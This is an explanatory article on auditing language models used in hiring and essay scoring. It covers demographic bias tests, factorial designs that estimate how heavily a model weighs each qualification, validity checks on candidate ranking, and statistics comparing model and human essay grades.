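When the same models rated the CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women scored higher by only 0.09 standard deviations, and no individual model's difference was significant after correction. A forced choice can turn a very small preference into a clear majority, because the model must pick one candidate even when both deserve an 8. Forced choices are therefore good for detecting a preference, but they exaggerate how much it would matter between candidates of different quality. This may also be why Vohra and Ravikiran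 found no gender effect in rankings that allowed ties and mixed strong profiles with weak ones, although they also tested newer models, which could explain the difference.

When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models slightly favored A, choosing it 52.3% of the time. When the gender assigned to each label was alternated, the models chose men and women equally often, so the CVs themselves did not explain the preference for women.

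### Names, dialect and stated identity

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of signalling a user's race or gender in 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and law. The cues were a first name, an explicit statement of race or gender, and an earlier conversation with a user from the group. For race, a fourth cue was a request rewritten in African American English.

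For both race and gender, at least two signals of the same group gave clearly opposite results in eight of the nine combinations of three models and three topics. A single signal disagreed with the majority of signals in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender, though the majority isn't necessarily right. Names rarely disagreed with it, but the researchers used three lists of names with nearly identical results, which may have helped names form the majority.

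One reason for the disagreement is that models don't always infer race from a name. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit statement, but only 8.6% to 35.6% of the time from names, depending on the list. The models Gaebler and colleagues tested usually recognised the intended race in teaching applications, but those applications included more than a first name, and Tonneau and colleagues allowed the answer "unknown". If an audit finds no gap between two sets of names, the reason may therefore be only that the model didn't infer race from them.

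A signal of identity can also change other features of a text. Rewriting a request in another dialect, for example, changes its wording, and so its presentation (P), along with the identity cue (C). In Tonneau and colleagues' study, OLMo-2, one of the three models, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models', so the effect probably came from the wording. The study looked at people asking for advice, not candidates under assessment, so its percentages may not carry over to hiring, but a hiring audit can also confuse the effect of wording with the effect of identity.

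A name can also suggest where someone was born. Morla and colleagues asked two models about the names in their audit. One rated people with Hispanic names as foreign-born 70% of the time, and the other did so every time. For Black and White names, neither model did so more than 10% of the time. A lower score for a Hispanic name could therefore reflect assumptions about immigration, and the researchers decline to interpret those results as effects of race.

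### Adding realistic company details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started from simple tests in which an instruction not to discriminate had removed most bias. They kept such instructions in every prompt and added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a rule to interview only the top 10% of candidates.

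Models that had shown little bias now produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. Where gaps appeared, they favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The models consistently justified their decisions in neutral-sounding terms, so reading their explanations would not have exposed the pattern.

A stricter standard may explain some of this. A slight preference rarely changes a decision when a model would interview almost everyone, but it changes more decisions when many candidates are close to the threshold. The stricter standard probably isn't the whole explanation, because company descriptions also produced gaps and different combinations of details had unpredictable effects.

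Realistic language doesn't always bring out bias. *Minimal But Conditional* tried to provoke it in three current models with weaker candidates, a more casual prompt and talk of culture fit, but differences by race and gender stayed very small. The two studies show that a result from a bare prompt may not hold for an employer's own prompt, but they used different models and materials, so we can't tell from them which details matter.

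An audit's materials can also create a false effect. *Minimal But Conditional* reports an apparent preference for candidates who seemed more experienced, but most of it came from how the researchers had built the résumés. Vohra and Ravikiran made a similar mistake when they reworded their instructions. Black names seemed to lose 0.32 rating points under one new wording, but the schedule had paired those names with weaker profiles. When they compared names on the same profiles, the effect of the wording was 0.01 points.

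### Scores and written summaries

Recruiters may read a model's summary of a résumé instead of a score. For *Bias in the Tails* (2026), Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues had four models write nearly a million such summaries, changing only the applicant's name to suggest one of eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed the applicant's fit for the job.

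When the applicant's name changed, the facts, average length and tone stayed largely the same. The assessment usually changed little, but occasionally it changed a lot. In one pair that Llama wrote for a chief executive's job, the version with an Asian woman's name credited the applicant with "the ability to direct staff", while the version with a Black man's name listed "staff management" as experience. To separate such changes from random variation, the researchers also ran each name twice. They counted a difference as large if it exceeded 95% of the differences between those repeats. With the three open models, changing the name produced large differences more often than repeating it did. With GPT-4o-mini, the two rates were close.

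Nghiem and colleagues then asked models to score each applicant's fit from 1 to 10. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the assessment sentence from summaries by Google's Gemma, scores for the eight versions of an applicant differed by two points or more in 14.0% of cases, compared with 5.4% when it read the résumé. No group scored consistently higher or lower, so an audit of group averages would have missed these differences. The figure was 5.9% with the full summary, which suggests that the danger is greatest when a reader relies on the final sentence. Of the assessments that changed sharply with the name, 72% to 88% also changed sharply when the researchers merely repeated the request, so the name mainly amplified instability that was already there.

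### A procedure for an audit

1. **Copy the real configuration.** Use the employer's prompt, model version and settings. In Young and Matthews' pain study, the same reference patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.
2. **Set the sample size.** Decide what difference would matter, then work out how many profiles it takes to detect it. For an effect half as large as the noise between repeated answers, Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles with three repeats under each group's names.
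3. **Plant a known disparity.** Lower one group's scores by the difference that matters in a copy of the results, and confirm that the analysis finds it. Include clearly stronger and weaker candidates to check that the model responds to quality.
4. **Use two instruments.** Collect separate ratings as well as side-by-side comparisons, and report whether the comparisons allowed ties.
5. **Rotate the order.** Put each group in every position equally often and on the same profiles. Check the balance again in any subset that gets its own analysis.
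6. **Use several cues.** Choose several names per group and at least one other signal. Ask the model what it infers from each, and report the results separately.
7. **Correct for multiple tests and report the limits.** List the planned comparisons in advance, apply the correction to all of them, and publish the minimum detectable effect beside every null result.

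## Varying qualifications independently to measure their weight in hiring

To measure how many points a résumé loses for a missing year of experience, a tester has to vary each qualification independently of the others. A factorial design does this by testing every combination of attribute levels. Regression then estimates each attribute's weight from the scores. Swapping only the name can't measure these weights because it leaves the qualifications unchanged.

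### How a factorial design separates the attributes

Suppose an employer has a model's scores for a thousand real developers and wants to know how much experience counted. Developers with more experience usually also have more completed projects, higher rates and better references. If they score higher, the employer can't tell from the scores alone how much of the difference is due to experience.

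A small example with two attributes shows how to solve this. Each cell gives one profile's score, calculated with weights from the Malt experiment.

| | Five past projects | No past projects |
|---|---|---|
| Five years' experience | 8.40 | 7.20 |
| One year's experience | 6.15 | 4.95 |

In a real pool, most people would probably fall in the top-left cell (experienced, with projects) or the bottom-right cell (beginners without projects). These cells differ by 3.45 points, and any split of that difference between experience and projects fits the data equally well. A factorial design fills all four cells. The rows then average 7.80 and 5.55, so experience is worth 2.25 points. The columns average 7.275 and 6.075, so past projects are worth 1.20 points. Both rows have the same mix of projects, and both columns have the same mix of experience, so the other attribute cancels out in each comparison.

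Ten attributes with two levels each produce 1,024 possible profiles, and adding one attribute with five levels raises that to 5,120. Running a language model costs little enough that it can score every combination. Researchers who study people can rarely collect so many ratings, so they often draw combinations at random, in what they call a conjoint experiment. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) used this method, asking job seekers to choose between pairs of hiring systems. Because the researchers drew each attribute's level independently, they could estimate its average marginal component effect, which is the mean change in the probability of choice when one level replaces another.

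### The Malt experiment

Hoffmann and colleagues built their profiles from ten attributes of web developers in France: name, skills, years of experience, education, daily rate, reputation on the platform, the size and industry of a past employer, and preferences for remote and part-time work. They took the values of these attributes from real profiles. The researchers gave Gemini 2.0 Flash each of the 10,800 profiles with each of 16 project briefs, for a total of 172,800 pairs. The briefs differed in the recruiter's name, the size of the company and the working arrangements. All offered €400 a day for six months and required Node.js and at least five years' experience.

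A freelancer who has completed no projects can't have reviews or a platform badge, so the researchers merged these signals into one reputation attribute with five levels. They also left out Arabic women's names, which are very rare among the platform's developers. The experiment therefore can't estimate how Gemini would score a woman with an Arabic name.

The researchers then fitted this equation to the scores:

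score = α + Σ βₖxₖ + Σ βₙmₙ + ε

- α is the expected score of a reference profile: a man with a European name, a master's degree, a strong reputation and everything the brief asks for.
- Each x equals 1 if the profile has a particular level of an attribute, such as a bachelor's degree, and 0 if it doesn't.
- Each m does the same for a match between profile and brief, such as a preference for remote work when the client wants someone on site.
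- Each β is the weight, in points, of the corresponding x or m.
- ε is whatever the weighted sum leaves unexplained.

Regression chooses the weights that minimize the squared errors. In a balanced factorial design, this gives the same answer as comparing averages. The weight for too little experience is the average score of pairs with one year of experience minus the average score of pairs with five. Each group has roughly 57,600 pairs.

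| Change from the reference profile | Effect on the score (0–10) |
|---|---|
| One year's experience instead of five | −2.25 |
| No projects on the platform | −1.2 |
| Distant skill (Angular) | −0.7 |
| One completed project | −0.56 |
| Prefers remote work, client wants on-site | −0.5 |
| Rate €100 below the client's offer | about −0.48 |
| Closely related skill (NestJS) | −0.3 |
| Part-time mismatch | *−0.09* |
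| Bachelor's degree instead of master's | −0.06 |
| Nine years' experience instead of five | +0.07 |
| Woman's European name | *+0.002* |
| Man's Arabic name | *+0.001* |

(Italics mark effects that chance could explain. The figure for the low rate follows from a percentage in the paper.)

Having four years less experience than the five the client asked for lowered a developer's score by 2.25 points, while having four years more raised it by only 0.07. The five-year requirement therefore worked much like a threshold. The design has only three levels of experience, so it can't show whether a developer with four years would receive a quarter of the penalty or nearly all of it.

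The ranking of qualifications also depends on the levels compared. Experience ranks first partly because the researchers compared one year with five. If they had compared four with five, platform reputation might have ranked first. When they repeated the experiment with writers of search-optimised web copy, skill mattered much more than it had for developers, which they say may partly reflect the skills they picked. A claim that a model gives experience the most weight therefore needs to include the size of the difference in experience tested.

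### Comparing two candidates

The weights allow a direct comparison between Marie and an invented rival, Claire. Claire has nine years' experience and asks for exactly €400, but she has never worked through the platform and knows Angular instead of Node.js. The reference profile scores about 8.4, a figure implied by another of the paper's percentages. Claire's expected score is

8.4 + 0.07 − 1.2 − 0.7 ≈ 6.6.

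Marie has one year's experience, a closely related skill and one completed project. Her rate is €50 above the offer, and deviations from the offer cost between 0.3 and 0.6 points. Her expected score is

8.4 − 2.25 − 0.3 − 0.56 − (0.3 to 0.6) ≈ 4.7 to 5.0.

Marie can't close this gap by improving everything except her experience. With the exact skill, the right rate and the best reputation on the platform, her expected score would still be only 6.15. She would overtake Claire if the job were on site and Claire wanted to work remotely, because Claire's score would fall to about 6.1. Giving Marie a man's name would change her score by about 0.002 points.

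These are averages, so the gap between a particular pair of profiles can differ from the prediction. The weighted sum explains 90% of the variance in scores, which have a standard deviation of 1.3, so the unexplained part has a standard deviation of about 1.3 × √0.10 ≈ 0.4 points. A predicted gap of 0.4 could easily reverse in practice, but the gap of more than 1.5 between Claire and the real Marie probably would not.

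### The penalty for charging too little

Gemini scored profiles of developers who asked for €300 a day about half a point lower than otherwise identical profiles at the client's price of €400, even though the lower rate would save the client about €13,000 over six months of full-time work. This penalty was nearly as large as the one for refusing to work on site.

Gemini's written justifications suggest that it infers inexperience from a low rate. One said that the rate "is below the offer, which may indicate limited experience." If price were an ordinary merit criterion, a lower rate would help or at least do no harm. Economists have long argued that buyers can read price as a signal of quality when they can't observe quality directly, and Hoffmann and colleagues interpret the penalty this way. But these profiles state the developer's years of experience, and the regression compares developers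 with the same number, so a low rate can't reveal a shortage of years. It could still suggest that the experience was poor, but it could also mean that the developer is new to the platform and wants a first review, or needs work quickly, in which case the client misses a good candidate at a low price.

The wording of the prompt could also explain the lower score, because it asked for the probability of hiring rather than the quality of the candidate. If clients do avoid cheap freelancers, the model may have accurately predicted their behaviour without judging merit. The researchers raise a similar possibility, that the model also considered whether the freelancer would accept the job.

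A tester could separate these explanations by asking for quality and probability of hiring in separate requests, or by adding a reason for the low rate to the profile, such as an introductory discount. If the penalty came from an inference about competence, that reason should shrink it. The penalty should also be smaller for developers with a long record of five-star projects, which anyone could check in the existing scores.

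### When the same weakness costs groups different amounts

An average weight can hide differences between groups. Suppose inexperience lowered men's scores by 2 points and women's by 2.5. The average penalty would be 2.25, and there would be no gap among fully qualified candidates. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one attribute depends on another. The researchers measured interactions by adding a term to the equation for each combination of group and attribute. If β is the penalty for men with European names and φ is the added term for another group, that group's penalty is β + φ.

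With everything else at the reference level, men with Arabic names scored 0.026 points below men with European names. Inexperience cost them 0.071 points less, and having no reputation on the platform cost them 0.068 points more. The gap between two otherwise identical men therefore depends on their weaknesses:

- no weakness: −0.026
- one year's experience: −0.026 + 0.071 = +0.045
- no projects on the platform: −0.026 − 0.068 = −0.094
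- both: −0.026 + 0.071 − 0.068 = −0.023

The advantages and disadvantages of an Arabic name largely cancel, so the average effect can be as small as 0.001, and a paired audit that reported only the average would miss them. Women with European names lost less than men for inexperience or a high rate, but more for a low rate or a background in another industry. Developers with bachelor's degrees lost about 0.07 points less for inexperience than those with master's degrees.

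Hoffmann and colleagues overstate these results when they describe them as "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" for different groups. The criteria were the same, and their weights differed by a few percent. The largest gap in the list, 0.094 points, is about 4% of the penalty for inexperience. An inexperienced man with an Arabic name lost about 2.18 points, while his counterpart lost 2.25. The paper also concludes that minority candidates are penalized more for a partial skill match, but its results for Arabic names show slightly more tolerance of distant skills.

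Small average effects can still matter to individuals. If Gemini gives mostly whole-number scores, an average loss of 0.094 means that roughly one profile in eleven loses a full point, and some of those will fall below the client's threshold. The evidence for the smallest effects is weaker than 172,800 pairs would suggest. The pairs share only 16 briefs, which is few for the method used to calculate uncertainty. Among dozens of interaction terms, a few will also look significant by chance.

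The weights also changed with the brief. Inexperience and rates that missed the target drew heavier penalties when the brief came from a large company, and skills, experience and reputation counted for more when the contract was remote. A client might well want the extra weight on these qualifications for remote work, since remote workers are harder to supervise. Profiles with women's or Arabic names also scored slightly lower for remote contracts, which is harder to defend. The recruiter's gender made no significant difference.

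### How far the weights generalise

The ranking check, in which skills overtook experience and names gained weight, calls for caution for another reason besides the doubt about its prompt. To compare rankings with scores, the researchers divided each weight by the sum of all the weights, so a factor's share can rise even when its effect stays the same. If experience has a weight of 2, skill 1 and a name 0.1, the name's share is 3.2%. If only the weight of experience changes, falling to 1, the name's share rises to 4.8%. Part of the apparent increase for names may therefore come from the fall in experience and reputation. It is still reasonable to be concerned that names matter more in rankings, because a model that has to put three similar profiles in order must separate them on some basis.

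The experiment is also limited to one model on one platform, with prompts in French and tidy profiles that give some attributes more space than others. Varying attributes independently produces unusual applicants, such as a developer with one year's experience and the platform's top reputation, and a model may respond to them differently than to typical applicants. The number of profiles is unclear, because the levels listed in the appendix multiply to 21,600, twice the number reported. If the team tied two attributes together to halve the total, the data can't fully separate their weights.

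### Measuring recruiters' weights

Whether −2.25 is too harsh depends on whom we compare Gemini with. Hoffmann and colleagues propose to have recruiters rate the same invented profiles, using a method from Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019) called incentivized résumé rating. Each recruiter receives recommendations of real candidates based on their ratings, so one who pretends to ignore inexperience will get inexperienced candidates. Sending fictitious applications to real employers also reveals preferences with real consequences, but it requires deceiving the employers and shows only whether each one called back. Ratings also distinguish between candidates whom the employer would have rejected anyway.

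No recruiter can rate 172,800 pairs, so each would rate a few dozen, and the researchers would pool many recruiters' answers. The researchers should then compare the ratios between weights as well as the weights themselves, because recruiters may use more of the scale than a model does. For example, if recruiters deducted 4.5 points for inexperience and 1.4 for a distant skill, their deductions would be twice Gemini's, but the ratio between the two deductions would be 3.2 in both cases.

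Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues, in *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching*, compared GPT-4's ratings of 736 real résumés with human ratings of the same résumés. Such data can show how closely the ratings agree, but qualifications on real résumés tend to occur together, so the data can't cleanly separate how much weight GPT-4 and the human raters gave each one. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), about 1,700 people with hiring experience in Britain and the United States chose between pairs of fictitious CVs. This design does isolate the effect of each attribute, and the study found that AI skills improved a candidate's chances, but the participants weren't making real hires.

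*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares factorial surveys of people with those of language models. Its descriptions of people combine group cues, such as gender or religion, with relevant information, such as education or experience. This design suits a comparison with recruiters, but the study is mainly about prejudice, not about how much a year of experience or a missing skill should count.

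### Whether the model can tell candidates apart

Measuring how much weight a model gives each qualification assumes that the model responds to qualifications at all. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested this assumption on 13 versions of eight chatbots, all available free in mid-2025. He wrote three résumés: a strong fit for a finance director's job, a moderate fit for an HR manager's job and a weak fit for a senior post in fraud prevention. Three experienced recruiters ranked them in that order. He then also submitted each résumé for the other two jobs.

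For the HR job, GPT-4o gave the HR manager 83, the fraud candidate 61 and the finance manager 24. Grok 3 gave them 92, 92 and 89. By Webster's calculation, the match between résumé and job accounted for 79% of the variation in GPT-4o's scores and none of the variation in Grok 3's.

He also wrote two résumés for a service worker with no finance experience and submitted them for the finance job. One was plain and well written, and the other used finance terms in absurd ways, such as mentioning overheard conversations about working capital. Grok 3 scored the plain résumé 15 and the one with finance terms 92. A reasoning model from the French company Mistral scored them 10 and 89.5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored both low. Grok 3 could evidently give an applicant a low score, but its scores seem to have depended on business vocabulary rather than on what the person had done. That would also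 explain why all three office workers scored around 90 for the HR job.

When Webster changed the names on the finance and HR résumés, Grok 3's average scores didn't change. A paired audit limited to those résumés would have given it a perfect result. He calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality", in which a model that barely distinguishes between candidates can't distinguish much between groups either. In the terms of the Malt experiment, nearly all the weights, including those on names, are close to zero.

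He also describes Grok 3 as unstable because of its low intraclass correlation, which compares how much scores vary between résumés with how much they vary when the same résumé is scored repeatedly. But this correlation can be low just because almost every résumé gets the same score, and Grok 3's repeated scores for the nameless résumés hardly varied. The criticism that Grok 3 doesn't distinguish between candidates is better supported. The study covers only three jobs and a handful of résumés, so it can reveal a basic failure, but passing it proves little.

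Language models seem to fail even more plainly in *You Are Rejected!* (Fu and Shi, 2025). Nine models played an HR expert at a Chinese technology company, and each judged nine candidates for a software engineering job. None of the 81 verdicts was "Not Recommended," and GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat strongly recommended all nine candidates.

The models judged answers to a personality questionnaire of 216 statements, not résumés. Other language models wrote eight of the nine sets of answers, using a prompt that described what recruiters want and told them to aim for a strong recommendation. The ninth was a reference set of the company's preferred answers. No candidate was clearly unsuitable, so the absence of rejections doesn't show that the models were unable to reject anyone. Two human volunteers also filled in the questionnaire, and both received only a recommendation with reservations in a test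 that included GPT-5-chat, so that model's verdicts could vary. More tellingly, seven of the nine models had reservations about the company's own preferred answers, so their standard differed from the employer's, whether or not it was too lenient.

A better test uses candidates whose ranking is known in advance. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, took 186 real job descriptions and had language models write a résumé that met the requirements of each. They then removed one to three required qualifications, or added one to three preferred ones, to create pairs in which one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more. Nine models picked the better candidate or declined to choose.

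Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model in the Malt experiment, chose correctly in 73% to 84% of pairs that differed by one qualification, depending on which model wrote the résumés. When the pairs differed by three qualifications, its accuracy rose to between 95% and 99%. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most accurate model on pairs that differed by one qualification, at 87% to 93%. A qualification could be as vague as "passion," so refusing to choose was sometimes reasonable. Accuracy fell by an average of 9 percentage points on anonymised real résumés from Reddit.

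Accuracy alone can hide how often a model picks the worse candidate. On software engineering jobs, Llama 3.1 8B was right in 74% of pairs and Llama 3.3 70B in 72%, but the smaller model picked the worse candidate in about 14% of pairs and the larger one in only about 2%. When the larger model didn't pick the better candidate, it mostly declined to choose. Given two equally qualified candidates, it declined 96% of the time, compared with 18% for the smaller model. An employer who sends undecided cases to a person could use the larger model much more safely.

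Tests of this kind show whether a model prefers better-qualified candidates, and a factorial design shows how much weight it gives each qualification. Gemini 2.0 Flash passes the easier comparisons, so its weights at Malt probably reflect a real, if imperfect, assessment of qualifications. Results also depend on the form of the question. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) removed and added qualifications in much the same way, and compared yes-or-no decisions, grades and numerical scores with a checklist that asked about the qualifications directly. With the checklist, every model reliably noticed the added qualifications. If a qualification has no weight in an overall score, the tester should therefore check whether the model can find it on the résumé before concluding that the model doesn't value it.

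## Which features of an essay earn a higher score

Testers tend to start from essays that students wrote, because an essay can't be assembled from parts the way Hoffmann and colleagues assembled freelancers' profiles. A better argument usually changes an essay's length, wording and structure as well. Testers measure features of each essay, such as its length or number of spelling mistakes, and use regression to estimate how strongly each feature predicts the model's score. They then do the same with human raters' scores for the same essays and compare the two sets of weights.

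### From published weights to inferred ones

The earliest automated scorers used the same kind of regression. LanguageCert, an examination provider, traces computer scoring to Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade of 1966. According to *ChatGPT vs. Machine Learning* (Kim, Mozer and colleagues, 2025), Page's program measured surface features, such as word count, average sentence length and the number of connecting words, and combined them by multiple regression. E-rater, which the American testing organisation ETS introduced in 1998, used more advanced measures of style and content. ETS published research on how e-rater worked, including a 2017 report on its grammar, usage, mechanics and style features and how it combined them. Critics complained that such systems rewarded the surface of a text, but the systems' designers had chosen the features and could look up the weight of each one.

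A language model can score an essay using a rubric, although nobody has chosen weights for features such as spelling or sentence length. Testers have to infer those weights from the scores, and they now do this with regression, the method Page used to build an essay scorer.

### Running the regression

1. Collect essays that already have human scores, ideally from two raters each. Have the model score them with the prompt that the school would use.
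2. Measure the same features of every essay, including some that reflect content, such as the number of reasons given.
3. Divide each feature and each set of scores by its standard deviation, so that the weights are comparable.
4. Fit the same equation twice:

   model score = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

   human score = c + d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + … + error

5. Subtract the human score from the model's score for each essay and regress the difference on the same features. Each coefficient is then b − d, the gap between the two weights, with its own margin of error.
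6. Repeat the comparison with the second human rater in place of the model. Two people also weight features differently, and this shows by how much.

If b is −0.3 for spelling mistakes, essays with one standard deviation more mistakes score 0.3 standard deviations lower than essays that are equal on every other measured feature. The coefficient accurately measures the weight the grader gives to spelling mistakes only if the equation includes every important feature.

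### When length and content rise together

Here are four invented essays on the car-free town centre.

| Essay | Words | Developed arguments | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 250 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 350 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 450 | 4 | 5 |

Every extra argument comes with another 100 words and another point. At least three explanations fit these scores perfectly:

- score = 1 + arguments
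- score = 0.5 + words / 100
- score = 0.75 + 0.5 × arguments + words / 200

A controlled edit can distinguish between the three formulas, which no calculation on these four essays can do. If the tester pads essay A to 450 words without adding an argument, the first formula predicts a score of 2, the second a 5 and the third a 3.5.

In real essays the two features aren't perfectly correlated, so regression can separate their effects, but less precisely than if they were unrelated. If their correlation is r, the standard error of each weight is 1 / √(1 − r²) times as large. At a correlation of 0.9, 505 essays give about as much information on each weight as 96 essays would if the features were unrelated.

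A larger sample solves that problem, but it doesn't help if the tester never measured the arguments, which software judges poorly even though it counts words easily. If the equation leaves arguments out, it attributes their effect to length, and the model appears to reward long essays even if it rewards only their content.

In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) infer that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B follows a rubric's content criteria more strictly than human raters do and avoids a human tendency to confuse length with quality. In ASAP 2.0, a collection of 24,728 essays by American pupils, word count had a correlation of 0.71 with the human scores but only 0.47 with the model's. But raters who cared only about argument would also favour longer essays if those essays contained more argument, and a model that missed some of the arguments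 would show a weaker correlation. In ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English, the model's scores correlated more strongly with length than the human scores did (0.33 against 0.18).

### Polished language and developed content

*Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models in EFL Essay Scoring*, a conference paper on English as a foreign language (EFL), measures 16 features of 505 English essays by Chinese high-school students and compares human scores with those of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The overall scores were highly consistent, but Qwen markedly favoured accurate grammar, sophisticated vocabulary and complex syntax, especially in high-scoring essays. Human raters tolerated small errors and put more emphasis on content and visual presentation. In Qwen's ratings, complex vocabulary also made up for mistakes in grammar and spelling.

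The abstract gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so it doesn't show how many marks an essay lost for a spelling mistake. The result for visual presentation also depends on what Qwen received. If the raters saw handwritten pages and Qwen received typed transcripts, it could not reward neat handwriting, and this difference reveals little about the standard it applies.

*Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) describes earlier analyses of such scorers as observational, meaning that they relate scores to features without intervening to change either. One of these is *Opening the blackbox of LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Wang, Chen, Huang and Lai, 2026), a journal article on the same question. The Qwen comparison is also observational, so a preference for grammar could partly reflect something that tends to accompany good grammar in students' essays.

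*AI as Essay Grader*, a summary of research at the Technical University of Munich, reports that GPT-4 tended to reward polished language and neat formatting when it graded German essays, while teachers paid particular attention to the logic of the plot and the quality of the main part. OpenAI's later model o1 came closer to the teachers, so this preference may be weaker in newer models.

Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, tested six GPT and Llama models without further training, as most teachers would probably use them. Compared with human raters, the models gave higher scores to short or underdeveloped essays and lower scores to longer ones with minor errors. A grammar checker found at least one error in every essay that the human raters had given full marks. The models often scored these essays lower and mentioned such errors in their feedback.

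Mathew and colleagues suggest that human raters forgive small errors when an essay is well developed, but point out that existing collections of essays can't test this. A test needs the same errors in both strong and weak essays, or the same essays with their errors corrected.

They also report that the models scored weak essays higher than the human raters did and strong essays lower, and conclude that models compress the scale. Part of this pattern would appear with any second rater. On one set of essays, Llama 3's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the human scores. Even if both sets of scores had the same average and spread, Llama 3 would on average have placed an essay only 57% as far from the middle as the human rater did. The second human rater, with a correlation of 0.72, would have placed it 72% as far. Comparing the spread of scores avoids this problem, and Kucia and colleagues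 found compression that way. With a short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B's scores on ASAP 2.0 had a standard deviation of 0.72, compared with 1.01 for the human scores.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

Most studies of essay scoring summarise agreement in one number, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the two scores) / (average squared difference if scores were paired at random)

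QWK is 1 when the two sets of scores are identical and 0 when they agree no better than chance. Because the formula squares each difference, one disagreement of two points counts as much as four disagreements of one point. For the teacher who gave four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the model that gave each of them one point more, the average squared difference is 1. Pairing the scores at random would give an average of 3.5, so QWK is 1 − 1/3.5 ≈ 0.71, with the entire shortfall from 1 due to the model's leniency.

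Kucia and colleagues calculated QWK for five open models (three sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS). The best result was 0.60, for Llama 3.1 70B on ASAP 2.0, where each essay has a single overall score. The largest Llama reached 0.59, but GPT-OSS-120B reached only 0.30. Agreement was lower where the models had to score separate traits. The best average was 0.32 on ELLIPSE, which has six traits, and 0.41 on DREsS, another collection of learners' essays, which has three. Kucia and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between holistic and analytic (trait-by-trait) scoring, but the collections also differ in their students, scales and raters, any of which could contribute.

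### Severity on grammar

On ELLIPSE, Llama 3.1 70B scored grammar and conventions (such as spelling and punctuation) about one point lower than human raters did on a 1-to-5 scale, but scored cohesion only 0.12 points lower. Kucia and colleagues suggest this may be because the prompt called the model an expert essay grader but didn't mention that the writers were learning English. Human raters often adjust their expectations to the student.

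Severity isn't the same as weight. A model that takes one point off every pupil's grammar mark is harsh, but the deduction doesn't change which pupils come out ahead. Low agreement can come from either cause, and the published averages allow a rough separation:

correlation = QWK × (σₕ² + σₘ² + d²) / (2σₕσₘ)

Here σₕ and σₘ are the standard deviations of the human and model scores, and d is the average difference between them. For grammar, with the shorter of two prompts, this gives

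0.203 × (0.69² + 0.54² + 1.04²) / (2 × 0.69 × 0.54) ≈ 0.50.

Adding 1.04 points to every grammar score would therefore raise QWK from 0.20 to about 0.49 without changing the order of the essays.

Kucia and colleagues recommend a correction of this kind, based on a small set of essays that people have also marked. On ELLIPSE, five essays, the smallest sample they tried, were usually enough to detect that a model was too harsh, but measuring how harsh takes more. By the same figures, five essays would leave a margin of error of roughly half a point on the grammar correction, and reducing that to a tenth of a point would take about 150 essays. The correction does not change the model's weights.

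### Short and long prompts

Kucia and colleagues gave each model two versions of the prompt. The keyword version contained only the trait names and the scale, and the guideline version added the full rubric, which describes each score level. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B. The last two columns are approximate because they apply the formula above to the published figures.

| Trait | QWK, keywords | QWK, guidelines | Average difference, keywords | Average difference, guidelines | Correlation, keywords | Correlation, guidelines |
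|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0: overall | 0.53 | 0.60 | −0.39 | −0.05 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| ELLIPSE: cohesion | 0.57 | 0.41 | −0.12 | −0.55 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| ELLIPSE: syntax | 0.41 | 0.27 | −0.48 | −0.73 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| ELLIPSE: vocabulary | 0.28 | 0.24 | −0.55 | −0.67 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| ELLIPSE: phraseology | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.74 | −1.07 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| ELLIPSE: conventions | 0.22 | 0.20 | −1.05 | −1.03 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
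| ELLIPSE: grammar | 0.20 | 0.16 | −1.04 | −0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| DREsS: language | 0.46 | 0.41 | −0.50 | −0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DREsS: organisation | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.24 | −0.40 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DREsS: content | 0.39 | 0.41 | +0.18 | +0.02 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

For overall scores, all five models agreed more with human raters when given guidelines rather than keywords. For separate traits, keywords usually worked better. On DREsS, all five models agreed more with the raters when given keywords. On ELLIPSE, two did better with keywords, two did better with guidelines, and one did equally well with both. Kucia and colleagues suggest that several long descriptions given at once interfere with one another and make the model too strict.

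The correlations support the claim about strictness. They differ by at most 0.06 between the two prompts, so the full rubric hardly changed how closely this model's ranking of the essays matched the human ranking. It mainly changed how harsh the scores were and how widely they spread. Mathew and colleagues similarly found that the same model tended to rank essays in the same order under different prompts.

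The gain from guidelines on ASAP 2.0 may also be partly due to the format of the answers. Llama 3.1 70B matched the human score exactly 17% of the time with keywords and 47% of the time with guidelines. If all the keyword scores had been whole numbers, the other 83% would have been at least one point off, and the average error would have been at least 0.83. The published average error is 0.73, so the model apparently gave some fractional scores even though the prompt asked for whole numbers.

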